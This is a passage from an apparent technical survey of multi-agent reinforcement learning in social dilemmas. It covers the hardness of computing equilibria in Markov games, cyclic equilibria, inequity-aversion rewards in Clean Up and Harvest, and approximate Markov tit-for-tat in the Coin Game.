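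Foster and colleagues show that no efficient method can keep the no-regret guarantee in every Markov game. Their argument relies on a class of search problems called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In the standard example, a solver starts at one end of a path in an exponentially large graph, can look up the neighbours of any point, and must find another endpoint. Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. If that is right, then:

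- For two players, no polynomial-time algorithm can always produce a sequence of policies with low regret for both, if the policies depend only on the current state and the step, and the players randomise independently.
- For three players, the same holds even if the policies can use the history of the episode, under a slightly stronger assumption about randomised algorithms.

Both results apply even to a central planner who knows the game and chooses everyone's policy. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes required can grow exponentially with the number of players, a further result that holds without any assumption about computation.

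An efficient algorithm exists for a weaker standard, which compares each player with policies that depend only on the current state. This is a serious limitation for social dilemmas because, unless the state records the last joint action, the comparison excludes tit-for-tat and every other policy that reacts to the co-player's actions.

### Which equilibria are hard to find?

Most of the policies discussed so far are *stationary*. They depend on the current state but not on the time, so they are easy to store and describe. A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a set of stationary policies, one per player, that are best replies to each other from every state. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that the problem belongs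 to PPAD and is as hard as any problem in it.

Finding a Markov perfect equilibrium is hard even with a single state. If the discount factor is also 0, a Markov perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, and finding one of those is already PPAD-complete. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and some games are much easier. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the two-state donation game, a Markov perfect equilibrium is easy to find because constant defection by both players is one.

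The difficulty of finding a coarse correlated equilibrium does depend on the number of states. In a matrix game, which has a single state, linear programming finds one quickly. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in a Markov game is PPAD-hard, even when there are only two players, they take turns, and the discount factor is 1/2.

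When players take turns, only one has a choice in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium is as strict a requirement as a Nash equilibrium. The proof builds a game that imitates a circuit. The probability of an action in one state represents a signal, and incentives in other states force the action probabilities there to match the output of a logic gate. An algorithm that finds the equilibrium therefore also solves the circuit. A one-round matrix game cannot link incentives across states in this way.

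That left open whether the problem is hard because players alternate in control. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, proved that it remains PPAD-complete when one player controls every transition, provided that both players affect the rewards. The problem becomes easy if the controlling player does not affect the rewards. If the players can use a shared random number, drawn at the start, to choose their stationary policies, no-regret learning can efficiently find an equilibrium in games with a single controller.

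None of the theorems described so far assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. AI models refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a faster algorithm that one of its internal models discovered, and Aaronson (2026) describes another, found by an OpenAI model, that runs in roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ time. A stronger corollary by Foster and colleagues, which rules out even somewhat slower algorithms and constant regret per episode, assumes a separate hypothesis, the "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD". The 3-SAT refutation does not by itself settle that hypothesis, but the corollary is now less secure than the main theorems.

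### Why Q-values may not be enough

The hardness results do not show how a familiar algorithm fails. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2006) gives an example with two states and two actions. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. *Keep* leaves the game in its current state, and *send* moves it to the other. Player 1 earns 1 for keeping and 3 whenever player 2 keeps. Player 2 earns 1 for keeping and 3 whenever player 1 sends. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 3/4.

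The players' preferences go round in a circle:

1. If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send.
2. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send.
3. If player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep.
4. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, which leads back to the start.

Therefore, no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Each player is then indifferent between its two actions because both have a Q-value of 4. Any mixture of the two actions is consistent with these Q-values, but only one mixture keeps the other player indifferent.

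Knowing both players' Q-values doesn't help either. Suppose player 1 earns 0.25 for sending instead of 0, and 3.25 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps. Every Q-value at equilibrium stays the same:

| | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's Q-values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Player 2's Q-values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Player 1's Q-values in state 2 (keep, send) | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
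| Player 2's Q-values in state 2 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Probability that player 1 sends | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability that player 2 sends | 5/12 | 1/2 |

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a twin with the same Q-values but different equilibrium policies, so no rule that computes policies from Q-values alone can be right in both games. This problem cannot arise in a repeated matrix game whose players ignore the past, because the Q-values are the entries of the payoff table plus a constant and contain everything needed to compute an equilibrium.

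The result rules out a class of methods based on value iteration, which repeatedly computes Q-values, selects an equilibrium of the resulting one-step game, and uses its payoffs in the next update. Zinkevich and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out methods that also use the values of the states. Their example is also not a social dilemma, although it could easily be attached to one by having the players first play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

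In the original game, value iteration that starts from zero follows the circle of preferences. Its first five updates select keep–keep, send–keep, send–send, keep–send and keep–keep again. Zinkevich and colleagues propose treating this cycle as the solution. In a *cyclic equilibrium*, players rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies, and no player gains by deviating at any point in the rotation. Unlike tit-for-tat, the rotation does not respond to the players' actions.

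They tested the idea on randomly generated games. When players took turns, value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99 per cent of games. When players moved simultaneously, one version found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99 per cent of games. In 26 per cent of the largest of these games, none of the versions tested reached a stationary equilibrium.

### Policies that depend on the time

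Dropping the demand for stationary policies also makes coarse correlated equilibria easy to compute. The standard method is backward induction, which lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) set out for games with a fixed number of steps:

1. In the last step, treat each state as a separate matrix game and solve it.
2. In the step before, add the expected value of the next state to every entry of the payoff tables, and solve those games.
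3. Continue back to the first step.

Each table is complete by the time the algorithm solves it. With stationary policies, the calculation is circular because the future values depend on the policy the algorithm is trying to find. The shortcut also works for a discounted game without a fixed end. Daskalakis and colleagues cut the game off after $\log(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, that is 46 steps.

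In the two-state donation game, this efficient method finds the worst equilibrium. Both players defect in the last step and earn 0 in either state, so one step earlier they have no reason to preserve the good state. They therefore defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step, as in a repeated game with a known last round. Yet in the game without a fixed end, patient players can stably cooperate in both states.

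Backward induction requires the rules of the game. *V-learning*, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, developed for several kinds of equilibrium, works from experience. Each agent keeps an estimate of the value of every state at every step of an episode, starting from the highest possible value, and runs a separate no-regret algorithm in each. On each visit, the agent

1. takes the action its no-regret algorithm picks, and observes its own reward and the next state;
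2. moves its estimate for the current state towards the reward plus the estimate for the next state, with a bonus for states it has visited rarely;
3. passes the result to the no-regret algorithm as the cost of that action.

Agents do not need to see each other's actions, and they do not store Q-values for joint actions. Ten agents with ten actions each would have ten billion joint actions per state.

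Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of episodes proportional to $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the largest number of actions any agent has, and $\epsilon$ the error. This bound is polynomial but not necessarily practical, since $H^5$ alone is $10^{15}$ for the 1,000-step episodes of Gathering. The theorem also assumes that agents see the full state, which they do not in Gathering.

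The agents play the equilibrium only after training. They use a shared random number to choose among their past policies, and choose again at each step from those they used on earlier visits to the current state. The final policy therefore depends on the history of the episode, and the agents must communicate once to share the random number. If PPAD is as hard as researchers believe, Foster and colleagues' two-player theorem implies that the policies used during training cannot guarantee low regret. Daskalakis and colleagues give another polynomial algorithm, whose final policy depends only on the state and the step.

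We can also infer less about cooperation from a coarse correlated equilibrium when a game has several steps. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma of exactly three rounds, a shared random number determines whether both players are meant to cooperate for the first 0, 1 or 2 rounds, with equal probability, and defect afterwards. If either defects early, the other defects for the rest of the game. A player who rejects the plan must choose a policy before the draw. The table shows that player's total payoff for each outcome of the draw, assuming that it also defects as soon as it has seen the co-player do so.

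| Policy | 0 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Defect from round 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Defect from round 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Defect from round 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.33 |

No policy beats following the plan, so the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium with some cooperation, even though both players know which round is the last. Convergence to this kind of equilibrium meant defection in the one-shot game, but over three rounds it could mean either constant defection or a plan like this one.

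The plan passes the test because the test ignores deviations by players who know what the plan tells them to do. A player who has heard the number 2 would rather defect in the second round and earn 8. A *correlated equilibrium* must also withstand such deviations, and under that stricter test cooperation breaks down, starting from the last round. V-learning can also find correlated equilibria, in $A$ times as many episodes.

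### What a Q-learner needs to remember

Most experiments use simpler learners, such as independent Q-learners. Against a fixed opponent, Q-learning keeps its single-agent guarantee, but the result depends on what the learner remembers. Suppose that its opponent plays tit-for-tat and the discount factor is 0.5. If the learner uses the last joint action as its state, it comes to the following Q-values:

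| Learner's own last action | Q-value of cooperating | Q-value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 6 | 5.5 |
| Defected | 3 | 2.5 |

It therefore learns to cooperate. A learner without memory has only two Q-values, one per action. If it cooperates with a fixed probability $x$, tit-for-tat also cooperates with probability $x$, independently of the learner's current action. Defecting then earns $1 + 3x$ on average and cooperating earns $3x$. The learner's Q-value for defecting ends up higher by exactly 1, because the retaliation arrives a round later and lowers the payoff of whichever action the learner takes then.

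Memory is not enough to guarantee cooperation when both players learn, because constant defection remains an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich support this point by citing Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites's 1996 study of Q-learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The behavior two Q-learners settle on depends on their learning rate and discount factor.

In the repeated game, researchers usually give the learner the last joint action as its state, which is all that tit-for-tat needs. The state of a Markov game may reveal less. In the two-state donation game, the bad state shows that at least one player defected in the previous step. A player who remembers cooperating can infer that the co-player defected, but a player who defected cannot tell whether the co-player did too. In the earlier example of a shared resource that players may empty by taking from it, a full resource reveals even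 less, because it often stays full after a player takes some.

### A moving target with delayed effects

A learning co-player makes the environment non-stationary in both settings, so a learner's old estimates may describe a co-player that no longer exists.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner can at least see such a change clearly. The four payoffs all differ, so a player can tell from its own payoff what the co-player just did. If the co-player stops cooperating after mutual cooperation, the learner finds out the next time that situation occurs.

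In the resource example, a player's reward does not depend on what the co-player does in the same step. Suppose the learner always takes and can see only whether the resource is full. The resource then empties with probability 0.2 per step if the co-player holds back and 0.6 if the co-player also takes. Because it can empty immediately in either case, the learner needs several episodes to distinguish a change in the co-player's policy from bad luck, and the policy may have changed again by then.

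Ordinary Q-learning adds a further delay because each update passes information back by only one step. If the damage from an action appears ten steps later, the learner may have to go through the same sequence about ten times before the action's Q-value reflects it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe methods that cope with changing opponents by forgetting old experience. This suits a repeated matrix game, where recent rounds are informative. When consequences are slow, a learner that forgets quickly may discard the evidence before it has connected the damage with its cause. Slower forgetting reduces that risk, but the learner may then keep responding to a policy the co-player has abandoned.

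## What happens to fairness-based rewards when the costs of defection arrive late?

If a learner fails to connect late damage with the act that caused it, its designer can add a penalty at the moment of the act. Du and colleagues describe the general technique, reward shaping, as adding an intrinsic reward to the one an agent gets from the game. Researchers call the extra reward a social preference if it depends on how the other players are doing. An altruistic agent, for example, receives a mix of its own reward and the group's average. Fairness-based rewards instead penalise an agent for earning more or less than the others. Economists developed them to explain how people behave in matrix games, where all payoffs arrive together. In a sequential dilemma, payoffs arrive at different times, so comparing the players' latest payoffs can be misleading.

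### Clean Up and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested fairness-based rewards in five-player versions of Clean Up and Harvest. An apple gives a reward of 1 in both games, and an episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps.

In Clean Up, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. On each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at 40 per cent. Every episode starts with the river in that state, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans it. The cleaner gets no reward for cleaning, and the new apples go to whoever is in the field.

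In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of regrowth per step | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A harvested apple with three neighbours takes an average of 20 steps to grow back, and one with a single neighbour takes 200. If players strip a patch completely, nothing grows back there for the rest of the episode.

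Players in both games can also fire a beam that lowers their own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In some other versions of Harvest, the beam removes its target for a while instead. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports that in earlier work on such a version, agents eventually kept the apples growing by removing rivals, so a lasting supply of apples is not in itself evidence of restraint.

### Dilemmas with many players

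With five players and two policies each, a full payoff table has 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues instead use a Schelling diagram, which shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. The numbers below are for an invented game in which each cooperator gives up 2 and raises everyone's payoff, including its own, by 1.

| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
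|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Payoff for defecting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Let $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$ be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when $k$ of the $N$ players cooperate. With $\ell$ cooperators among the others, a player chooses between $R_c(\ell+1)$ and $R_d(\ell)$. The game is a social dilemma under these conditions:

1. Everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$. Here this is 3 against 0.
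2. Everyone prefers universal cooperation to being the only cooperator. Here this is 3 against −1.
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. Here both hold.

A dilemma is *intertemporal* if defecting is the best policy over any short enough period, whatever the others do. In Clean Up, a player who looks only a few steps ahead should stay in the field.

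Hughes and colleagues had to produce cooperators and defectors to draw the diagrams for their own games. In Harvest, they altered the environment so that some agents could not pick apples in sparse areas. In Clean Up, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward. Both games met the conditions.

The delay also hides the benefits of other players' work. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that language models in a similar cleaning game saw only their own apple rewards, so they could attribute those rewards to harvesting and overlook their teammates' cleaning.

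### Inequity aversion in a matrix game

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known model of fairness in 1999. If the players earn $r_1, \dots, r_N$, player $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i \times \text{behind}_i - \beta_i \times \text{ahead}_i.$$

Here $\text{behind}_i$ is the total amount by which richer players out-earn player $i$, and $\text{ahead}_i$ is the total amount by which player $i$ out-earns poorer players, each divided by the number of other players, $N-1$. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and $\beta_i$ measures how much it dislikes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these dislikes envy and guilt.

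In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the players earn the same after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so R stays at 3 and P at 1. A player who exploits a cooperator is 4 ahead, which changes T from 4 to $4 - 4\beta$. The victim is 4 behind, which changes S from 0 to $-4\alpha$. Cooperation is the better reply to cooperation once

$$\beta > \frac{T-R}{T-S} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Enough guilt removes greed, the incentive to defect against a cooperator, and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium for any weights on guilt and envy, because guilt doesn't reduce fear, the incentive to defect against a defector, and envy increases it.

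### Equal totals at different moments

Suppose two players, A and B, take turns eating one apple per step. After four steps each has eaten two, so there is no inequality to correct. The table shows A's utility if the formula compares rewards step by step, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

| Step | A's reward | B's reward | A's utility | A's trace | B's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
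| 2 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 1.63 | 1.81 |

A's total utility is −8.1, and so is B's. Both would be better off if neither ate anything, which would give them 0.

Hughes and colleagues compare running totals instead, in which older rewards gradually lose weight. They call these smoothed totals traces, and update them on each step:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

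Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how quickly past rewards fade. The agent still receives its actual reward $r_i^t$, but the penalties for envy and guilt now depend on differences between traces. Every agent can see everyone's trace. The last two columns of the table use $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$.

The benefit of traces is clearest over a longer period. If A and B keep taking turns, the gap between their traces settles at about 0.53, alternately in A's favour and in B's. If A takes every apple, the gap grows to 10. A step-by-step comparison gives a gap of 1 in both cases, so it penalises sharing about as heavily as monopoly. Traces reduce the penalty on sharing but do not remove it. With an envy weight of 5, a gap of 0.53 still subtracts about 2.6 from a player's reward every second step, when the player earns only one apple every two steps.

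The same weight can also have a very different effect in the two kinds of game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a guilt weight of 0.05 is far too small to deter defection. In the monopoly example, it reduces A's reward by half an apple on every step, because A's lead accumulates. A researcher who estimates the weights from people's choices in a matrix game therefore can't simply reuse them in a Markov game.

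### Guilt in Clean Up, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five independent agents with a policy-gradient method. Agents with no social preference failed to reach good outcomes in either game. Inequity aversion worked best with the weights used above, 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt, but each kind of aversion helped mainly in one game.

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement; two of the five agents regularly cleaned | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
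| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent of five had it |

In Clean Up, a guilty agent can reduce its lead by cleaning, which produces apples for others to eat, and it quickly discovers this by trial and error. In Harvest, an agent's lead depends on which apples happen to be near it, so guilt is an unreliable signal of when to hold back.

Envy changes co-players' behavior through fines. With four co-players and an envy weight of 5, each unit of a co-player's lead lowers the envious agent's reward by 1.25 per step. Giving up 1 unit of reward to take 50 from that co-player can therefore be worthwhile, and the others learn to avoid the conduct that attracts fines, which in Harvest is overharvesting. In Clean Up, a fine may discourage staying in the field, but it doesn't make cleaning attractive.

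Hughes and colleagues delayed the fairness penalties to test whether their benefit depended on timing. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Clean Up, and delayed envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. This supports their explanation that inequity aversion acts as an early warning, because the agent receives a penalty when it takes more than its share, long before the apples run out.

Fines and guilt both have drawbacks. Each successful fine destroys 51 apples' worth of reward, and Hughes and colleagues describe the reward lost to fines in Harvest as huge. Guilt avoids this waste, but agents that feel guilt are easy to exploit, so it works only if most of the group has it.

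In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that independent learners often failed to cooperate in four sequential dilemmas even when they could punish each other. Their own agents use a network to learn which of a co-player's actions harm them most, then punish in proportion to the harm and stop if punishment has no effect. In a foraging game with 12 agents, the group earned 439 with this method and 61 when the network was untrained. But the network learns from the punisher's reward on the same step, so it may well miss a defection whose cost arrives much later. The four games did not include Clean Up or Harvest.

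### Looking forward instead of back

A trace includes only the rewards an agent has already earned, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poorly rewarded, even if it is about to collect the apples its cleaning produced.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* accounts for late costs by comparing agents' discounted returns from the current step onwards. It combines a concern for equality with altruism, and in the main experiments each agent gave its own return a weight of 0.3 and its co-player's 0.7. In a two-player version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion. Average reward per step was 0.31, compared with 0.14 under inequity aversion. In two-player Harvest, the combined method earned 0.72, inequity aversion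 0.43 and selfish learning 0.49, but each was run with only one random seed. Much of the gain may come from altruism, since changing the fairness setting made little difference in Harvest until it became extreme.

### When players are not alike

Inequity aversion treats any difference in reward as a sign of unfair behavior. *Fairness over Equality* gives a prisoner's dilemma where this is wrong. The payoffs are years in prison, and one prisoner serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the victim three. Comparing the raw payoffs would make the victim feel guilty and the defector envious.

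The same happened in a ten-player version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. *Social value orientation*, which here penalised agents if their own trace differed from the average of the others', gave better returns. But the low earners used their beams, which remove the target for 25 steps, mainly against the high earners. Attacking a more successful agent reduces inequality even if that agent has done nothing wrong.

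The proposed repair measures each agent against its own range:

$$\text{adjusted trace} = \frac{\text{current trace} - \text{lowest so far}}{\text{highest so far} - \text{lowest so far}}.$$

Rescaling the two prisoners' payoffs in a similar way gives them identical tables. Agents with more influence over the environment can also have larger fairness weights. Agents can pass on estimates of one another's traces when they meet, so no agent needs to see the whole group. With these changes, low and high earners in Harvest both harvested actively, returns rose, and the targeted attacks disappeared.

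The repair also discards information about how much agents earn relative to each other. Two agents whose traces are both at their personal maximum look equally well off, even if one earns ten times as much as the other. This is appropriate if the difference comes from the agents themselves, but not if one has been taking the other's share.

### When rewards change during learning

Even if all players are alike, rewards may change in size while they learn, for instance because demand changes or a sensor wears out. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects several methods that add penalties or payments between agents.

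One of these methods, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value $x$. Cooperation is then the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma if $x$ is at least $P - S$ and at least $(T-R)/3$. With the payoffs used here, a token worth 1 is enough. If every payoff triples, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the token must be worth 3.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, in which the payment comes from the rewards themselves:

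1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. Both agents adjust their rewards by the difference, with the most exploited neighbour determining the size of the adjustment.

When a defector earns 4 from a cooperator that averages 0, the fairness-based reward subtracts 4 from the defector's payoff. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. This swaps T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, with S, the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Cooperation is then better by 3 whatever the other player does. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change which action is better.

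The experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and Harvest with 12 agents. In the coin game, taking a coin of another agent's colour earns 1 but costs that agent 2. Each method had 20 runs under four schedules of reward change, including a steady rise to five times the original rewards and a decline to about 2 per cent of them. DRIVE maintained cooperation throughout, apart from brief dips under one schedule when rewards came close to zero. MATE did well with constant rewards, but when rewards changed, it did well only in Harvest under the steady rise. Inequity-averse agents never did better than ordinary learners in the coin games.

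For inequity aversion, the choice of weights may matter more than the changing rewards. If all rewards triple, the differences between players triple too, and so do the penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma that Altmann and colleagues used, if rewards are compared round by round, cooperation is the better reply to cooperation only when the guilt weight is above 1/3. They used a weight of 0.05, which had worked for Hughes and colleagues in Clean Up.

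DRIVE depends on agents reporting honestly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false differences and penalise neighbours that have done nothing wrong.

### When players cannot see each other's rewards

Inequity aversion normally requires every agent to know the others' rewards. This information is available in a simulation but often not in the real world. Mohamed and colleagues withheld it. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applied the same model to the others' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place.

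The experiments used Clean Up with five agents, Commons Harvest with seven, and Escape Room. In Escape Room, some agents must give up 1 unit of reward to pull a lever before others can leave and collect 10. Each chosen method had eight new training runs. The best versions reached the highest possible group reward in Escape Room, while ordinary learners never learned to pull the lever.

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards did better than agents that knew the true rewards. The estimating agents had the advantage of also judging how promising each player's position was, so they did not mistake a cleaner for a poor agent. Agents that knew the true rewards looked only at past earnings. Those with a high guilt weight stopped eating, because any agent that had just eaten appeared far ahead.

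Clean Up also showed that a group total can be misleading. Benevolent agents that knew the true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The estimating agents with inequity aversion collected about 12 per cent fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

Commons Harvest was harder for inequity-averse agents. Those with the true rewards, built to the 2018 design, ended with an average group total of −1,935, equal to about 38 fines. They nearly stopped harvesting or fined one another. In 2018, envy had greatly improved results in a similar game with five agents, so its success in Harvest seems to depend on details such as group size, the learning algorithm and the weights.

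The estimates also have limits. When agents saw only a 15-by-15 window of the map, inequity aversion combined with the forward-looking judgement stopped working because agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist. A purely benevolent preference still worked when it changed how strongly the agent reinforced each action rather than the reward itself. During training, all agents could still see one another's observations and actions, and in the main experiments each event was worth the same to every agent.

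### Has the reward solved the dilemma or replaced it?

When both players have a guilt weight above 1/4, the earlier game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A critic can object that the designer has given the agents a different game in which cooperation is easier, without showing how self-interested agents learn to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues similarly object that training agents to maximise the group's total reward assumes away the problem of how altruism arises in individuals. They defend inequity aversion as a model of preferences that many people seem to have.

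*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) takes the objection further, arguing that intrinsic rewards are often created from nothing and "may not be rational to adopt" for a self-interested agent.

The usual reply is that agents do not choose their own objectives. A company that deploys a fleet of robots decides what each one learns to maximise, and can include the welfare of the others. Altmann and colleagues describe adjusting immediate payoffs in this way as standard practice in reward design. This is a good reply when one designer controls every agent. The test is then whether the group does better on the original rewards, with any fines included.

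*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) shows that when a designer controls only one agent, making that agent care about its partner's reward can still help in a two-by-two Stag Hunt. The two-state donation game is a Stag Hunt when its long-run payoffs are R = 10, P = 0, S = −5 and T = 9. If one agent maximises the sum of both payoffs, cooperating gives it 20 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting gives it 4 and 0. It therefore always cooperates, its selfish partner does best by cooperating too, and both earn 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change also makes the agent cooperate, but its partner then defects and earns 4 while the agent earns 0. A self-interested designer therefore has good reason to build such an agent for the donation game but not for the prisoner's dilemma.

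Willis and colleagues instead propose that agents commit in advance to giving each other a share of what they earn. These transfers add no new reward, and each agent can check whether the agreement benefits it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes the best choice for both players once each keeps less than 75 per cent of its payoff. However, the agreement must be enforceable, and a transfer arrives only when the reward does, so agents get no early warning that a patch will later fail. The agents that Willis and colleagues trained in Commons Harvest did not need this warning because they had learned to harvest sustainably before they began to share rewards.

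## How can an agent reciprocate when defection is spread over many steps?

Tit-for-tat copies its co-player's last move. In a grid world, that move may have been a step to the left, which could be part of a cooperative plan or an uncooperative one, so copying it would achieve nothing. To reciprocate there, an agent has to judge its co-player's behaviour over many steps and respond with a sequence of actions of its own.

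### Coins

Researchers have tested several ways of reciprocating in Coins, also called the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced. Two players, red and blue, move around a 5-by-5 board. When the board has no coin, a red or blue coin appears in a random place with probability 0.1 per step. A player earns 1 point by moving onto any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

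Cooperating means collecting only coins of one's own colour, and defecting means collecting every coin. Suppose one coin of each colour appears, and each player has an even chance of getting a coin that both want. The table compares the resulting payoffs with the average totals per game that Lerer and Peysakhovich measured with trained agents.

| Payoff | Own policy | Co-player's policy | Calculated, per pair of coins | Measured, per game |
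|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | cooperate | cooperate | 1 | 68 |
| P | defect | defect | 0 | 2 |
| S | cooperate | defect | −0.5 | −56 |
| T | defect | cooperate | 1.5 | 109 |

Both columns form a prisoner's dilemma. The measured values of S and T are a little more extreme than the calculated ones, and are consistent with a defector winning about 60 per cent of the contested coins.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

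Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent learns a cooperative and a selfish policy before it meets its partner, then switches between them within a single game. They call the method approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT:

1. Train a pair of agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. This gives the cooperative policy.
2. Train another pair in which each agent maximises its own reward. This gives the selfish policy.
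3. Start the game with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, check whether the cooperative policy would have made the same move. If so, the partner's debit for that step is 0.
4. If not, simulate the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations begin with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The debit is the difference in the partner's average reward.
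5. Add up the debits, and keep cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
6. When the total crosses the threshold, use more simulations to find a number of steps, $k$, for which mutual defection would cost the partner more than it has gained.
7. Play the selfish policy for $k$ steps, reset the total to zero and return to cooperation.

In symbols, if the partner takes action $a_2$ in state $s$, the debit is

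$$d = Q_2^{CC}(s, a_2) - Q_2^{CC}(s, \pi_2^C(s)),$$

where $Q_2^{CC}$ is the partner's Q-value when both players cooperate afterwards. In the exact version of the method, which has no threshold, the punishment starts in the next state, $s'$, and its length must satisfy

$$V_2^{CC}(s') - V_2^{D_kC}(s') > \alpha d.$$

The second value is what the partner gets if both players defect for $k$ steps and then cooperate. The factor $\alpha$ is above 1 so that the punishment exceeds the gain. A partner who takes one coin of the wrong colour gains about 1. By the rough calculation above, mutual defection lowers each player's reward by 1 per pair of coins, so the punishment has to last for slightly more than two coins.

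Lerer and Peysakhovich designed this switching rule by hand because learners tend to settle on constant defection even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their test, learners reliably came to cooperate only if the temptation to defect was so low that cooperating was the better choice in a single round. This was true even when play began as if both players had just cooperated.

### What the theorem assumes

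Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner who knows everything about an amTFT agent does best to cooperate while the agent cooperates and to defect while the agent is punishing. Two such agents that start by cooperating therefore never stop. The theorem has several conditions:

- Mutual defection must be costly enough for the partner in every state, as in the condition given earlier for punishment within one episode. That condition divides the largest one-step gain by the discount factor because the punishment starts one step late.
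- During a punishment of any length, the partner must have no better reply than the selfish policy.
- The agent must know the policies and Q-values exactly.
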